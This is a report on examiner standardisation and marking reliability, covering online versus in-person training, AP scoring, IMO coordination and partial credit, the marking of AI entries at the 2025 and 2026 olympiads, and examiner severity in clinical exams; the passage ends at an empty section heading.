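Senior examiners still meet, but assistant examiners no longer travel to do so. For on-screen marking, the senior examiners first meet to mark at least 35 scripts, according to *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*. They choose the sample scripts, revise the mark scheme and settle the definitive marks, which serve as consensus scores, although the principal examiner generally makes the final decision. They typically have only a day or two to prepare the materials for an exam, and there are about 18,000 exams a year. On papers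 with many candidates, the team leaders attend a separate meeting a few days later.

Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020) sets out four stages for examiners. They learn to use the software, read the mark scheme alongside some real answers, practise marking with feedback, and take an approval test. Under the guidance, the board should show an examiner the definitive mark and the reasons for it as soon as they submit a practice mark. A team leader should also give personal feedback, ideally within 24 hours and partly by phone or video.

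The reasons matter because an examiner can reach the right mark in the wrong way. In one of Ofqual's examples, the examiner and the principal examiner both give an answer three marks, but one of the examiner's ticks is on the wrong point. Comparing marks would miss the mistake, and the examiner could go on to reward that point in answers that deserve less. A trainer in a meeting might discover this by asking the examiner to explain the mark. With the software, examiners can find the mistake only if they read the explanation, and Morin and colleagues observed some who did so only when their mark was wrong.

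Online standardisation often fell short of the guidance Ofqual later wrote. Morin and colleagues surveyed 12,681 examiners who had standardised online in 2016. During practice, 70% could see written reasons for all or most of the marks, but 17% could see none. Only 56% received personal feedback after practice, although 90% did after the approval test. The respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent all examiners.

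One maths examiner also said that many experienced examiners don't follow the intended order, which is to finish all the practice questions, talk to the team leader and then take the test. Instead, they practise one question and take its test immediately, while the answers are fresh in their minds. A test taken that soon after practice partly measures memory. The temptation is understandable, because her board had recently tightened the limit from two wrong answers out of ten to one. An examiner who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of passing the old test but only a 38% chance of passing the new one.

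### Experiments on meetings and online training

*The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Distributed Online, Regional Online, and Regional Face-to-Face* (Wolfe, Matthews and Vickers, 2010) compared three groups of 40 experienced essay graders. One group trained and scored online from remote locations such as their homes. Another trained and scored online at a scoring centre, and the third trained at the centre with a trainer at the front of the room. All of them scored the same 400 student essays on screen, on a four-point scale.

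| | Online, remote | Online, at a centre | With a trainer, at a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of training | 3.4 | 4.75 | 12 |
| Hours to score 400 essays | 15.0 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Exact agreement with the consensus score | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Correlation with the consensus score | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Correlation with other graders' average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The groups were equally accurate, but the online groups took at most a little over a third as long to train as the in-person group. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that in-person training takes longer because the trainer spends time on introductions, paper and individual questions, and because a group can go only as fast as its slowest member. At the speed they worked, the remote graders could score about 230 more essays in the 8.6 hours they saved. With 40 graders in each group, the margin of error on the difference in exact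 agreement is about three percentage points, so a trainer could still have made a small difference to accuracy.

Two features of the design could have hidden an advantage of face-to-face training. The researchers matched the groups on background instead of assigning people at random, and 45% of the remote graders had graduate degrees, compared with 20% of the others. The trainer also had to explain each score from the same written annotations that the online graders saw. This made the comparison fair, but it prevented the trainer from doing some of what a good trainer does, such as finding a new explanation when the first one fails.

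The results also support the suspicion that qualifying tests are easier than live work. In all three training groups, 98% of graders reached 70% exact agreement on at least one of three ten-essay qualifying sets. But the graders were right only 57% of the time on the 400 essays, and at that accuracy only about 67% would be expected to qualify. A 98% pass rate would be expected if they were right about 73% of the time.

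Raikes, Fidler and Gill (2010), in *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking*, randomly assigned 24 psychology examiners in England to groups. Half of the examiners were new to examining. All of them marked a batch of answers, studied the same written guidance and sample marks, had a phone call with the person who set the correct marks, and then marked another batch. Half also attended a meeting in Cambridge, where they went through sample answers and could ask as many questions as they liked.

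Standardisation brought the marks closer to the correct ones on almost every type of question, with or without the meeting. The meeting helped slightly on short questions worth two marks. On the essays, the new examiners who stayed at home improved more than those who attended. On one short question worth four marks, everybody got worse after standardisation, and the meeting was particularly bad for the new examiners. The researchers don't explain this, but the guidance for that question may have been misleading, and the meeting may have reinforced it.

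Raikes and colleagues call the benefit of the meeting "variable, small and questionable." They ran 18 significance tests on the effects of the meeting and of experience. Seven results were significant, three of them only just, and one would probably look significant by chance. The essays were factual and had a prescriptive mark scheme, so a meeting might help more with looser writing. The examiners at home still had the phone call, so the experiment compares a meeting plus a call with a call alone, and does not test training without any human contact.

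Examiners in both groups also improved on similar questions that their training hadn't covered. They evidently learned something about marking in general, which suggests that experienced examiners need less standardisation.

Other comparisons reached similar results. Chamberlain and Taylor, in *Online or face-to-face*, randomly assigned 89 experienced examiners to one of the two kinds of training. Each examiner marked 30 GCSE history scripts before training and 30 afterwards, and both groups improved by comparable amounts. According to Morin and colleagues, before training the examiners already ranked the scripts much as the principal examiner did, perhaps because the mark scheme alone had given them much of the guidance they needed.

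*Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) compared two teams of eight who graded undergraduates' English, one trained online and the other face to face. According to Wolfe and colleagues' summary, both kinds of training reduced severity, inaccuracy and central tendency, and the online team's grading ended up more alike. With eight people in each team, one unusual grader could produce that difference.

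These experiments agree with Raczynski's Georgia study, in which self-paced graders were about as accurate as those who trained in groups. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a British review, also cites several studies that report large savings from online training and no harm to accuracy. The evidence is better for experienced graders than for new ones, since the only new examiners in the comparisons above are the 12 in the Cambridge experiment. *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)* (Powers, Kubota and colleagues, 1998) found that training improved accuracy most among inexperienced readers, so weak training would presumably reduce their accuracy more.

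AP could test whether the results apply to its own readers, since every reader's queue now contains validity responses. A simple comparison of on-site and at-home readers would be misleading, because people who choose to travel for a week may differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning some willing readers to work on site or at home would solve this.

The savings could be large. College Board says that AP readers usually spend a full day learning the rubric, and ETS pays them $30 an hour for training as well as scoring, so an eight-hour training day for 31,000 readers costs about $7.4 million before travel.

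### What a meeting can add

Wolfe's and Raikes's experiments measured whether graders matched marks that senior people had set before training started. Another purpose of a meeting is to improve the marks and the mark scheme, and these experiments couldn't detect whether a meeting did this. Classroom teachers may notice that students have understood a question in a way its author didn't expect. A physics examiner told Morin and colleagues that, under the old system, examiners saw scripts before the meeting and could raise specific problems there. If an examiner persuades the principal examiner to accept another answer, every candidate benefits.

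In Ofqual's *Quality of marking qualitative research study* (2014), senior examiners said that online standardisation had removed a key source of feedback, because meetings had kept them in touch with practising teachers. They also found the online process less instructive and more isolating for examiners. Examiners asked for a return to meetings for some types of exam paper.

A discussion may also convey things that a written explanation doesn't. Researchers whom Morin and colleagues cite argue that examples are powerful because people talk about them. If a rubric requires a "developed" explanation, graders can work out together what that means by discussing why one answer is developed and a similar one isn't. In Wolfe's study, the supervisors' logs suggest that graders with a trainer in the room asked for help more often and were more likely to ask about the writing, while the online graders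 asked more about logistics and software. The extra questions didn't produce better scores, at least on essays that came with good annotations.

Raikes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Baird, Greatorex and Bell tested whether negotiation itself helps. Some experienced GCSE history examiners attended meetings where they agreed on an interpretation of the mark scheme together, while others attended meetings where the principal examiner tried to impose one. Neither kind of meeting improved their marking reliability. Experienced examiners may already have shared most of the interpretation, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit for newcomers or for a new type of question.

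The case for meeting in person is stronger on morale. In a 2008 pilot that Morin and colleagues describe, more than 97% of the examiners found online standardisation isolating, and two thirds of those doing it for the first time said they understood the mark scheme in less depth. By 2016, examiners had become fairly positive about it, but 52% still counted not meeting their team leader as a disadvantage, and 48% missed in-depth discussion of the mark scheme. 70% liked choosing when to work, and 63% liked not having to travel.

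People who had attended meetings in the past were less satisfied with the online system. About 62% of them rated their satisfaction above 6 out of 10, compared with 78% of those who had never attended one. The meetings may have been better, or people who were used to them may dislike having to change.

Contact with a team leader seems to improve examiners' morale more than their marking. In a 2014 trial that Morin and colleagues describe, team leaders trained in giving feedback contacted one group of examiners three times during live marking, while another group had the usual support. The first group felt more confident and enjoyed the work more, but its marking was no more reliable. Happier examiners may stay longer, which would reduce the cost of recruiting and training new ones. Keeping them might also improve accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. One British study found that examiners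 become more reliable with time, but Palermo found no effect of scoring experience in his American data.

AP also uses the Reading as professional development. College Board reports that 99% of people who have taken part in more than one Reading say it has improved their teaching. A first-time reader at the 2026 Reading in Cincinnati wrote for Perfection Learning that they left more confident in teaching the course, and advised others to consider going in person. These are reasonable grounds for paying for graders' travel, even if remote grading would be just as accurate.

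### Deference in the room

A meeting can also produce agreement that doesn't last. Another account in Inside Higher Ed describes a daily exercise in which AP readers raised their hands to show how they had scored a sample essay. On the first day, the question leader called out the scores from 9 down. Later, she started near the score she expected and lumped the lowest scores together. This saved time, but readers with unusual scores no longer had to show them.

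Suppose five readers at a table of eight privately give an essay a 4 and the other three give it a 6. If the leader starts by asking who has a 4, the three may well raise their hands too. The leader then sees eight matching scores and moves on without anyone explaining to the three why the essay isn't a 6. They will probably give a similar essay a 6 in live scoring.

Deference does more damage when leaders are choosing the benchmarks, because thousands of readers may then learn the wrong score. Suppose five leaders must decide whether an essay is a 3 or a 4, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. A majority vote of their independent scores will be right 84% of the time. If the other four follow whoever speaks first, the group will be right only 70% of the time, and its decision will look unanimous. The Post-it notes at AP's sample selection could guard against this if no leader reads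 a colleague's note before scoring the essay.

The simplest protection is for graders to score alone before any discussion, as careful range-finding panels do. Scoring software can collect the scores automatically, and a trainer in a room can collect them on slips of paper. A group on a video call can then discuss the essays its members scored differently, which gives remote graders some of the benefit of meeting in person without the travel.

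This protects the first score but not the discussion that follows. ETS considers past performance when deciding whom to invite back to the AP Reading, and it judges that performance partly by comparing a reader's scores with the correct ones. A reader who thinks the benchmark is wrong therefore has a good reason to keep quiet about it, whether in person or on Zoom.

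## How do olympiad markers agree on scores without sample scripts?

Markers at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have to settle their marking scheme before any contestant has seen the problem, whereas AP leaders can read real essays before they teach anyone how to score them. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students that began in 1959, and more than 100 countries now send up to six contestants each. Contestants have two sittings of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Each answer is a written proof, scored in whole points from 0 to 7.

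Markers at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), called coordinators, get a briefing but no anchor responses. They agree on each mark in a meeting with the leaders of the contestant's team, who have an interest in a higher mark.

### From the problem to the mark

Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), the host country supplies a chief coordinator and, for each problem, a problem captain and a team of coordinators. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who was a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, describes the work in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), a post on his blog vEnhance. The coordinators first try the problem themselves, then meet to compare the possible solutions.

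Next, the team writes the marking scheme. It lists the likely steps in a solution and the marks for each, along with the likely mistakes and the marks to deduct for each. In 2024, Chen's team took most of a day to write the first draft. The Jury, made up of the leaders of all the national teams, approves the schemes before the contest. There is no range-finding because there are no scripts yet, and Chen calls this one of the hardest parts of the job.

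The scripts arrive soon after the exam. Chen's 2024 problem was on the second day of the exam, so he read scripts from about 3 p.m. to 1 a.m., and the meetings began the next morning. In 2025 his table had about 100 scripts, in languages that included Bulgarian, Persian and Mongolian, though handwriting often gave him more trouble than the language. Meanwhile, each team's leader and deputy leader mark their team's scripts using the same scheme.

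Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy. The leader translates where necessary and makes the best honest case for the student, while the coordinators try to treat every country alike. In *Contest Rules FAQs* (2024), Chen repeats a joke that leaders are defence attorneys and coordinators prosecutors, but says the meetings are much friendlier than that. As a coordinator at the online contest in 2020, he quite often offered a higher score than the leader had, because he had deciphered a passage that matched an item in the scheme. When the two sides agree, they sign a form.

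If the coordinators and the team leader can't agree on a score, they take the script to the problem captain, and then to the chief coordinator. If the team leader still objects, the chief coordinator recommends a score to the Jury, which decides by majority vote. The 2024 coordinators never had to consider taking a score to the Jury, according to the mathematician Imre Leader, who had briefed them.

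Every member of the Jury has a team in the contest, so the Jury isn't neutral. The European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) gives the final decision on a disputed mark to a committee of seven leaders. Under EGMO's *Guidelines for the Appeal Committee*, a member who brings an appeal steps aside for that case, and both sides propose a mark and explain it. The committee has to follow the approved marking scheme, which it can change only in special situations and with permission from the chair of the Jury and the chief coordinator. This protects students whose marks are already settled, since changing the scheme for one script could make the earlier marks unfair.

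Coordinators from the host country might favour its students, so the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem mark those students' scripts, with help from the problem captain.

### Why middle scores are rare

Chen sets out the traditional meaning of each score in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024).

| Score | What the script contains |
|---|---|
| 7 | A complete solution |
| 6 | A solution with a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired |
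| 5 | A solution with a small gap or mistake away from the central idea |
| 3 or 4 | Rare |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases, or pages of writing that lead nowhere |

If a script essentially solves the problem, the marker starts from 7 and takes points off. If a main idea is missing, the marker starts from 0 and adds points. In *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), written for USEMO, Chen says that scores of 3 and 4 occur mostly in strange cases and two-part problems.

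Points for partial progress often don't simply add up. Graders describe one common scheme as "2 + 2 = 7," meaning that either half of a problem earns 2 points and both halves earn 7. A 2021 USEMO problem asked for all the whole numbers *n* for which 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly *n* divisors. In one approach, which splits 2ⁿ − 1 into factors, proving that one of the factors is a perfect square earned 2 points, and narrowing *n* down to powers of 2 and three times powers of 2 earned 3. A student who did both but got no further received 3 points, not 5. Deductions worked the same way, so a complete solution with two small errors lost points only for the larger one.

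Chen wants a student's total to reflect how many problems the student solved. In his example, Alice solves problems 1 and 2 and gets 14 points. Bob solves problems 1 and 3 and gets 19, because a generous captain gives him 5 points for unfinished work on problem 2. Both solved two problems, and the difference in their scores comes mostly from the marking scheme.

The gap in the middle of the scale probably also helps markers agree, because few scripts are close to the line between solved and unsolved. But when two markers disagree about that line, their scores differ by at least three points, and one point can decide a medal. The minimum for gold in 2026 was 29, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), so a student with four perfect solutions needed one more point from the other two problems.

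The marks of that year's second-placed team, in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), mostly fit the pattern. Of its 36 marks, 26 were 7s and five were 0s or 1s. The rest were two 5s and three 4s. All three 4s were on problem 3, which suggests that the scheme gave 4 points for reaching a particular stage.

Chen complains that IMO schemes increasingly divide a problem into pieces and add up the points. A 2018 scheme, for example, gave a point for showing that no term of a certain sequence could be zero. He worries that students will learn to hunt for such points instead of trying to solve the problem. He publishes the USEMO schemes in full but would hesitate to publish the IMO's, which as far as he knows aren't available anywhere. An outsider marking a script to the IMO standard therefore has to guess what partial work is worth.

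### A scheme that fitted and one that missed

In Chen's 2024 problem, a snail named Turbo tries to get from the top row to the bottom row of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. If Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top, but he remembers where it was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he reaches the bottom, which is three.

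Two attempts may not be enough, because Turbo could meet the second row's monster on the first and the third row's monster on the next. With three, he can use the first to walk along the second row until he finds its monster. If the monster isn't at the edge, he can go around it on either side and step into the cell below it. The rest of that column is safe, because a column has only one monster. The third row's monster can block only one of the two ways around, so he needs at most two more attempts.

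If the first monster is at the edge, there is only one way around, and another monster may block it. Turbo then zigzags down the grid, away from that edge. If he meets a second monster, the rest of its row must be safe, so on the last attempt he walks back along that row to the edge and goes down the column below the first monster.

For almost every script, only two of the marking scheme's 11 items mattered. One gave a point for the idea behind the easier case, and the other for the idea behind the harder one. The coordinators had also worked out a nearly complete description of the strategies that succeed in three attempts, so they knew roughly what a correct script had to look like before they read any. Most scripts got 0, 1 or 7.

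The wording of the two items was mathematically exact but clumsy, and Chen spent most of several meetings explaining it to leaders, using an appendix of figures that he had largely made himself. The coordinators already shared an understanding of the items after spending a day together on the problem, while the leaders had to get it from the document and from him.

In 2025, Chen's problem concerned functions *f* on the positive integers for which *f*(*a*) divides *bᵃ* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all *a* and *b*. Contestants had to find the smallest constant *c* such that *f*(*n*) is at most *cn* for every such function and all *n*. The answer is 4, and a full solution has to prove that *f*(*n*) never exceeds 4*n* and give a function for which *f*(*n*) = 4*n* for some *n*.

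The coordinators spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that, Chen thinks, they never had to use. Three situations that did come up were missing from the scheme:

- The student proved that *f*(*p*) = 1 for large primes *p*, but only by assuming that *f* equals 1 at some number above 1.
- The student's value of *c* was too low because of a small, fixable mistake in counting powers of 2.
- The student's example worked except that it had *f*(2) = 8.

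The last mistake is easy to make because the function in such an example equals 1 at odd numbers, so the rule requires *f*(2) to divide *b*² − 1 for every odd *b*, and 8 always does. But setting *b* equal to *a* shows that *f*(*a*) must divide *aᵃ*, so *f*(2) must divide 4. A marker could treat this as a slip that the student could easily repair and give a 6, while a stricter one could say that the example fails, so half of the problem is missing.

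Sample scripts would have helped here, because a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing a mistake that 5% of students make. USEMO graders try out the marking schemes on a few randomly chosen scripts before marking starts. They have time to do this because students sit the exam at a weekend, the captains draft the schemes from Monday to Wednesday, and marking starts on about Friday. The IMO has only an evening between the second exam and the first meetings.

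The missing cases don't seem to have done much harm. Chen thought his problem was the cleanest to coordinate that year, while most of the others "had a really rough time." The scheme was strict, and he had to call the problem captain over several times to confirm this to a leader.

### What does the work of anchors

Olympiad markers can agree on many scores without sample scripts because a mathematician can check whether a proof is complete without seeing anyone else's. Essay graders, by contrast, need anchors to know what a score of 4 looks like. The IMO says it marks solutions on correctness, completeness and clarity. According to Chen, there are no points for style, so clarity matters only because graders can't give marks for an argument they can't understand.

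Chen says that standards for partial credit vary dramatically between countries and are in some sense part of a national culture. He describes the United States as one of the strictest and the IMO as more generous. Two excellent mathematicians could therefore agree on exactly what a student had proved in an unfinished solution and still give it a 1 and a 3. The worked cases in the scheme are there to settle such differences, much as annotated anchors do.

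Chen advises captains not to try to foresee every bizarre mistake. The scheme should cover normal scripts, and a single captain should decide the few that don't fit, so that similar scripts get the same treatment. This makes the marks for unusual scripts consistent but not necessarily right, since a captain who misjudges an unfamiliar method will repeat the error on every script that uses it.

The leader is a check on the coordinators that ordinary testing programmes don't have. A leader may work hard to see how a student's unusual approach could have been completed, and can point out a line that the coordinators misread. The coordinators can compare the script with dozens of others on the same problem.

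But leaders have less reason to point out mistakes that benefit their students. Suppose the coordinators' first marks are too low on five scripts in 100 and too high on another five. If leaders get four of the low marks corrected and point out one of the high ones, one low mark and four high marks remain. This would matter little if all leaders did it equally, but a persuasive leader could gain points that a shy one wouldn't. The IMO could test for this by recording the coordinators' first marks and comparing them with the final ones for each country.

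### AI scripts at the 2025 contest

The organisers of the 2025 IMO in Australia invited AI companies to send representatives. Students sat the exam on 15 and 16 July. *Cómo los gigantes de la IA intentaron tomar al asalto el último* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish newspaper El País, reports that on 17 July Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, wrote to the coordinators to ask whether they would also mark the companies' solutions.

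The coordinators, who are unpaid and were short of sleep, refused. They asked the companies to wait at least a week after the closing ceremony before announcing any results, and said that companies that profited from the marking should contribute to the IMO. They also objected on scientific grounds that the schemes were written for people, to whom a marker can attribute intention and understanding, and that they didn't know what information or algorithms the AI models used.

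This objection partly holds even for a proof that anyone can check. A 6 is for a slip that the contestant could have repaired, so a marker who reads "it is easy to see that" has to judge whether the student could see it. Coordinators have learned over years what students tend to know when they write such things, but they may misjudge an AI model that writes the same words. The objection matters much less when the proof is complete, because the marker has no gap to interpret.

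Dolinar told El País that the decision to invite the companies came quite late. He had thought marking six companies' solutions would be like marking six more students, and had asked only for volunteers with time to spare.

A volunteer grader writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on the night of the closing ceremony, within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner that followed, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark solutions by the company's model on the spot. A grader in that position has no problem captain to consult, no team leader to question and no other scripts to compare.

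The companies and the organisers describe the marking differently.

| | Companies | Organisers and coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| Who marked the proofs | OpenAI used three former medallists, each working independently. Google says IMO coordinators and experts "officially graded and certified" its results. | The coordinators refused the general request. The author of *IMO 2025* says that consulting a couple of individual coordinators is not official grading. |
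| Conditions | OpenAI says its model had two sessions of 4.5 hours, with no tools or internet. | Dolinar says the IMO can't validate the methods or the computing power. |
| When to announce | Google says the IMO Board asked companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. | Dolinar says the IMO asked for a week's wait. Everyone agreed except OpenAI, which didn't reply. |

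Zira Daily (2025) gives the details of OpenAI's marking, and OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei describes its conditions in a statement in *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*. Willison, a software blogger, reproduces the statement from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He also quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said the company had spoken to someone on the IMO board before sharing its results.

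Google's account and the coordinators' can both be true. Dolinar had asked for volunteers, so some coordinators may have marked Google's proofs after the group as a whole declined. Google would then have had markers who knew the scheme and had just applied it to students. But that wouldn't be coordination, which needs a second, independent reading by a leader and an appeal route. OpenAI's own evaluators could check a proof, but they would have had to guess what the IMO scheme deducted for a small gap.

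A single point mattered more than usual in 2025. Google scored 35 with five complete solutions, exactly the minimum for gold, so one lost point would have made it a silver. A point matters much less for judging what the models can do, because a proof that deserves a 6 is still nearly perfect.

Markers see only the submitted proofs, so the marking also can't show how the companies produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* objects that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge best. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution, eight attempts raise its chance of submitting one to 94%.

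### How the 2026 entries were marked

The AI entries had a separate evaluation at the 2026 contest in Shanghai. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and the companies had to submit solutions within a time limit, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, each announced a perfect score of 42. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

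Most of the detail about the marking comes from Xiaohongshu, which says that the contest committee organised it and that the rules banned all human intervention, including hints, edits and choosing between several solutions. That would be a clear improvement on laptops at a dinner. The ban on choosing covers people, though. Asharq Al-Awsat points out that an AI system may itself try many approaches and check them before it submits a proof, and the companies haven't published how many attempts their systems made or how much computing power they used.

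Neither newspaper reports who marked the AI proofs, whether they used the students' scheme, or whether anyone argued for the AI's marks as a team leader does for a student's. The IMO's 2026 regulations don't mention AI entries. The lack of an advocate would matter little for a perfect score, which could not have been raised. Having a second independent marker look for gaps and publishing the proofs would be more useful checks.

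The AI scores also came from company announcements, and a company with a poor score can choose not to announce it. The IMO, by contrast, publishes every student's mark on every problem, including the zeros. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he gave the 2026 problems to four other AI models and that all four scored 42. AFP's report doesn't say who marked those proofs either.

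## Does training correct hawks and doves in clinical examinations?

In most clinical examinations, the examiner has to watch, judge and score a student's performance at the same time. The examiner can't revisit the performance after the student leaves, whereas an olympiad marker can reread a proof before settling on a score.

The usual format is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a circuit of short stations. At each one, an examiner watches the student carry out a task, such as examining a patient's heart or taking a medical history, often with an actor playing the patient. The examiner scores the performance on a checklist or a few broad criteria, and in many exams also gives an overall grade. If all students go round the same circuit, a hawk lowers everyone's score equally. But large exams run several circuits in parallel with different examiners, so a student's result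 can depend on which circuit they join.

### How much of a score comes from the examiner

The most direct way to measure severity is to have two examiners watch the same performance. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed PACES, the clinical exam that doctors take to join the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. Two examiners watch each candidate on each of seven tasks and independently give a mark from 1 to 4. If examiner A regularly gives lower marks than B, and B gives lower marks than C, then A is probably harsher than C, even if A and C have never worked together.

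The researchers used a Rasch model, which puts candidates, tasks and examiners on one scale. In its standard form, it is

$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = C - T - E - M_k$$

where P_k is the probability of getting mark *k*, P_{k−1} is the probability of getting the next mark down, C is the candidate's ability, T is the difficulty of the task, E is the examiner's severity and M_k is how hard that mark is to reach. Across 10,145 candidates and 1,259 examiners, the standard deviation was 0.87 for candidates, 0.33 for examiners and 0.10 for tasks. Squaring these gives the shares of the variation, which were about 87%, 12% and 1%. Most examiners were near the middle, so "hawk" and "dove" describe the ends of a range and not two kinds of people.

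Two other studies give quite different figures. Faherty, Counihan and colleagues (2020), in *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, cite a 2008 study by Harasym and colleagues of an OSCE on communication skills, in which examiners accounted for 44% of the variation and student ability for 10.3%. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 442 sittings of PLAB 2, an 18-station exam for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the UK's National Health Service. One examiner at each station scores three criteria (domains) and gives an overall grade.

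| Exam | Examiners' share | Candidates' share | Examiners' share without unexplained variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACES | 12% | 87% | 12% |
| Communication OSCE | 44% | 10% | Unknown |
| PLAB 2, domain scores | 16% | 11% | 47% |
| PLAB 2, overall grades | 8% | 10% | 33% |

The figures for PACES and PLAB 2 aren't comparable, mainly because they are shares of different totals, as the last column shows. Homer counts all the variation in the scores, including the part his model can't explain, which is 67% for domain scores and 76% for grades. Some of that unexplained variation arises because a candidate is good at one station and bad at another, or because an examiner likes a particular candidate. McManus and colleagues counted only the variation due to candidates, tasks and examiners. Calculated their way, the share of variation in domain scores due to examiners is about four times as large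 in PLAB 2 as in PACES.

The examiners' share of the variation also depends on how much the candidates differ in ability. If the PACES candidates had been half as spread out, the same examiners would have accounted for 35% of the variation instead of 12%. An exam whose candidates are all fairly competent will have a larger examiner share, even if its examiners are no worse.

PACES examiners may also be more careful because a colleague is marking beside them, as McManus and colleagues suggest. In PACES, examiners varied only slightly more on communication tasks than on physical examinations, and candidates varied more too, so examiners accounted for no larger a share of the variation in marks. This suggests that Harasym's figure is not high simply because the exam tested communication, even though good communication is harder to define than a correct heart examination.

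When McManus and colleagues adjusted the marks for examiner severity, the result changed for about one candidate in 24, with 2.6% going from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail.

### What happens when examiners are trained

Examiners' severity seems to be a fairly lasting habit, which training would have to change. McManus and colleagues estimated severity separately for an earlier and a later period, and the two estimates correlated at 0.60 among examiners who had assessed at least 200 candidates.

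*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that tried to do this. Nearly all of those on calibration used frame-of-reference training, usually with videos of students as the practice responses. *A pilot study of marking accuracy and mental workload* (Byrne, Soskova and colleagues, 2016) followed 20 doctors through a medical school's standard training. It was small but gave unusual detail about examiners' errors. The table shows this study and four others from the review.

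| Study | Examiners | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newble, 1980 | 18 | None, 30 minutes or 2.5 hours | No significant gain in agreement two months later |
| Pell, 2008 | Examiners at a 12-station OSCE | None or half a day | Trained examiners gave lower marks; accuracy not measured |
| Weitz, 2014 | 21 | None or 90 minutes | Trained examiners gave lower marks and were no more accurate |
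| Byrne and colleagues, 2016 | 20 | About 2.5 hours for everyone | No significant gain over four practice videos |
| Align, 2026 | 171 at 12 medical schools | None or 35 minutes | No gain overall; better accuracy on borderline performances |

Most of these studies were too small to rule out a useful effect. In the 2012 meta-analysis, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. If training works that well for clinical examiners, a trial like Weitz's, which split 21 of them into two groups, has only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference, so its failure to find one is weak evidence against training.

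Align is much harder to dismiss, because a trial with 171 examiners would have about a 90% chance of detecting the same effect. It randomly assigned examiners to training or no training. The trained group watched an excellent and a borderline performance of an asthma consultation, received the agreed scores with reasons, and discussed them. Both groups then scored two new performances, one borderline and one good. Training made no difference overall, but it improved accuracy on the borderline performance and reduced the variability of the most extreme examiners.

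Those two gains were secondary results, which are more likely than the main result to be due to chance. They do make sense, though, because the trained examiners had just seen a borderline performance of the same task, and mistakes in grading borderline students are the kind that change a student's result.

Byrne and colleagues also found that borderline performances were the hardest to mark. The examiners' average error was 0.47 marks per checklist item on a borderline fail and 0.24 on an excellent performance. An examiner can give an excellent student the top mark on nearly every item, but has to decide how much credit a borderline student deserves for each half-finished step. The examiners' average error fell from 0.40 on the first video of a task to 0.31 on the second. This improvement didn't carry over to a different task, which suggests that examiners should practise on the station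 they are going to examine.

The abstract of that study gives a p value of 0.547 for the effect of training, but in the results that figure is for a comparison between two types of station. The p value for change across the four videos is 0.076. The study had only 20 examiners and no untrained group, so it can't show that the training was useless. Some examiners were still inaccurate. The median error in a student's total was 4 marks out of 57, and the largest was 15. The school treated completing the session as evidence of competence, so it had no qualifying test to identify examiners who made errors that large.

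The doctors also wore a device on the arm that vibrated at random until they tapped its screen. Their responses were often slow, which the researchers take as a sign of mental overload, and training did not significantly improve them. If examiners miss part of a performance because they are busy filling in the checklist, knowing the standard better won't help much.

Longer training hasn't reliably worked better. In Newble's study, 2.5 hours of training helped no more than 30 minutes, and in a 2012 study by Preusche and colleagues, examiners who attended a three-hour workshop varied more than untrained ones. The most encouraging controlled study is by Watari and colleagues (2023), who gave one group of physiotherapists two 90-minute online discussions of sample videos and gave another only an explanation of the rubric. The first group was more accurate afterwards and still more accurate a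 month later. The training didn't help those who were already accurate.

### Training for ratings at work

Researchers have also run randomised trials of training for doctors who rate trainees caring for real patients. Cook and colleagues (2009) tested training on the mini-CEX, a rating form for a short observed encounter with a patient, and found no significant effect on reliability or accuracy. Holmboe and colleagues (2004) found that training in observation made doctors stricter, although Faherty and colleagues describe the increase in strictness as inconsistent.

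A later trial had a better result. In 2023, Kogan and colleagues, including Holmboe, improved the accuracy of workplace ratings with training that Thampy and colleagues describe as intensive and made up of several components. That might be a reason to try more than a short workshop for OSCE examiners too. But an OSCE station lasts a few minutes and gives everyone the same task, while workplace patients differ, so results from one setting may not apply to the other.

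### Stricter without being more accurate

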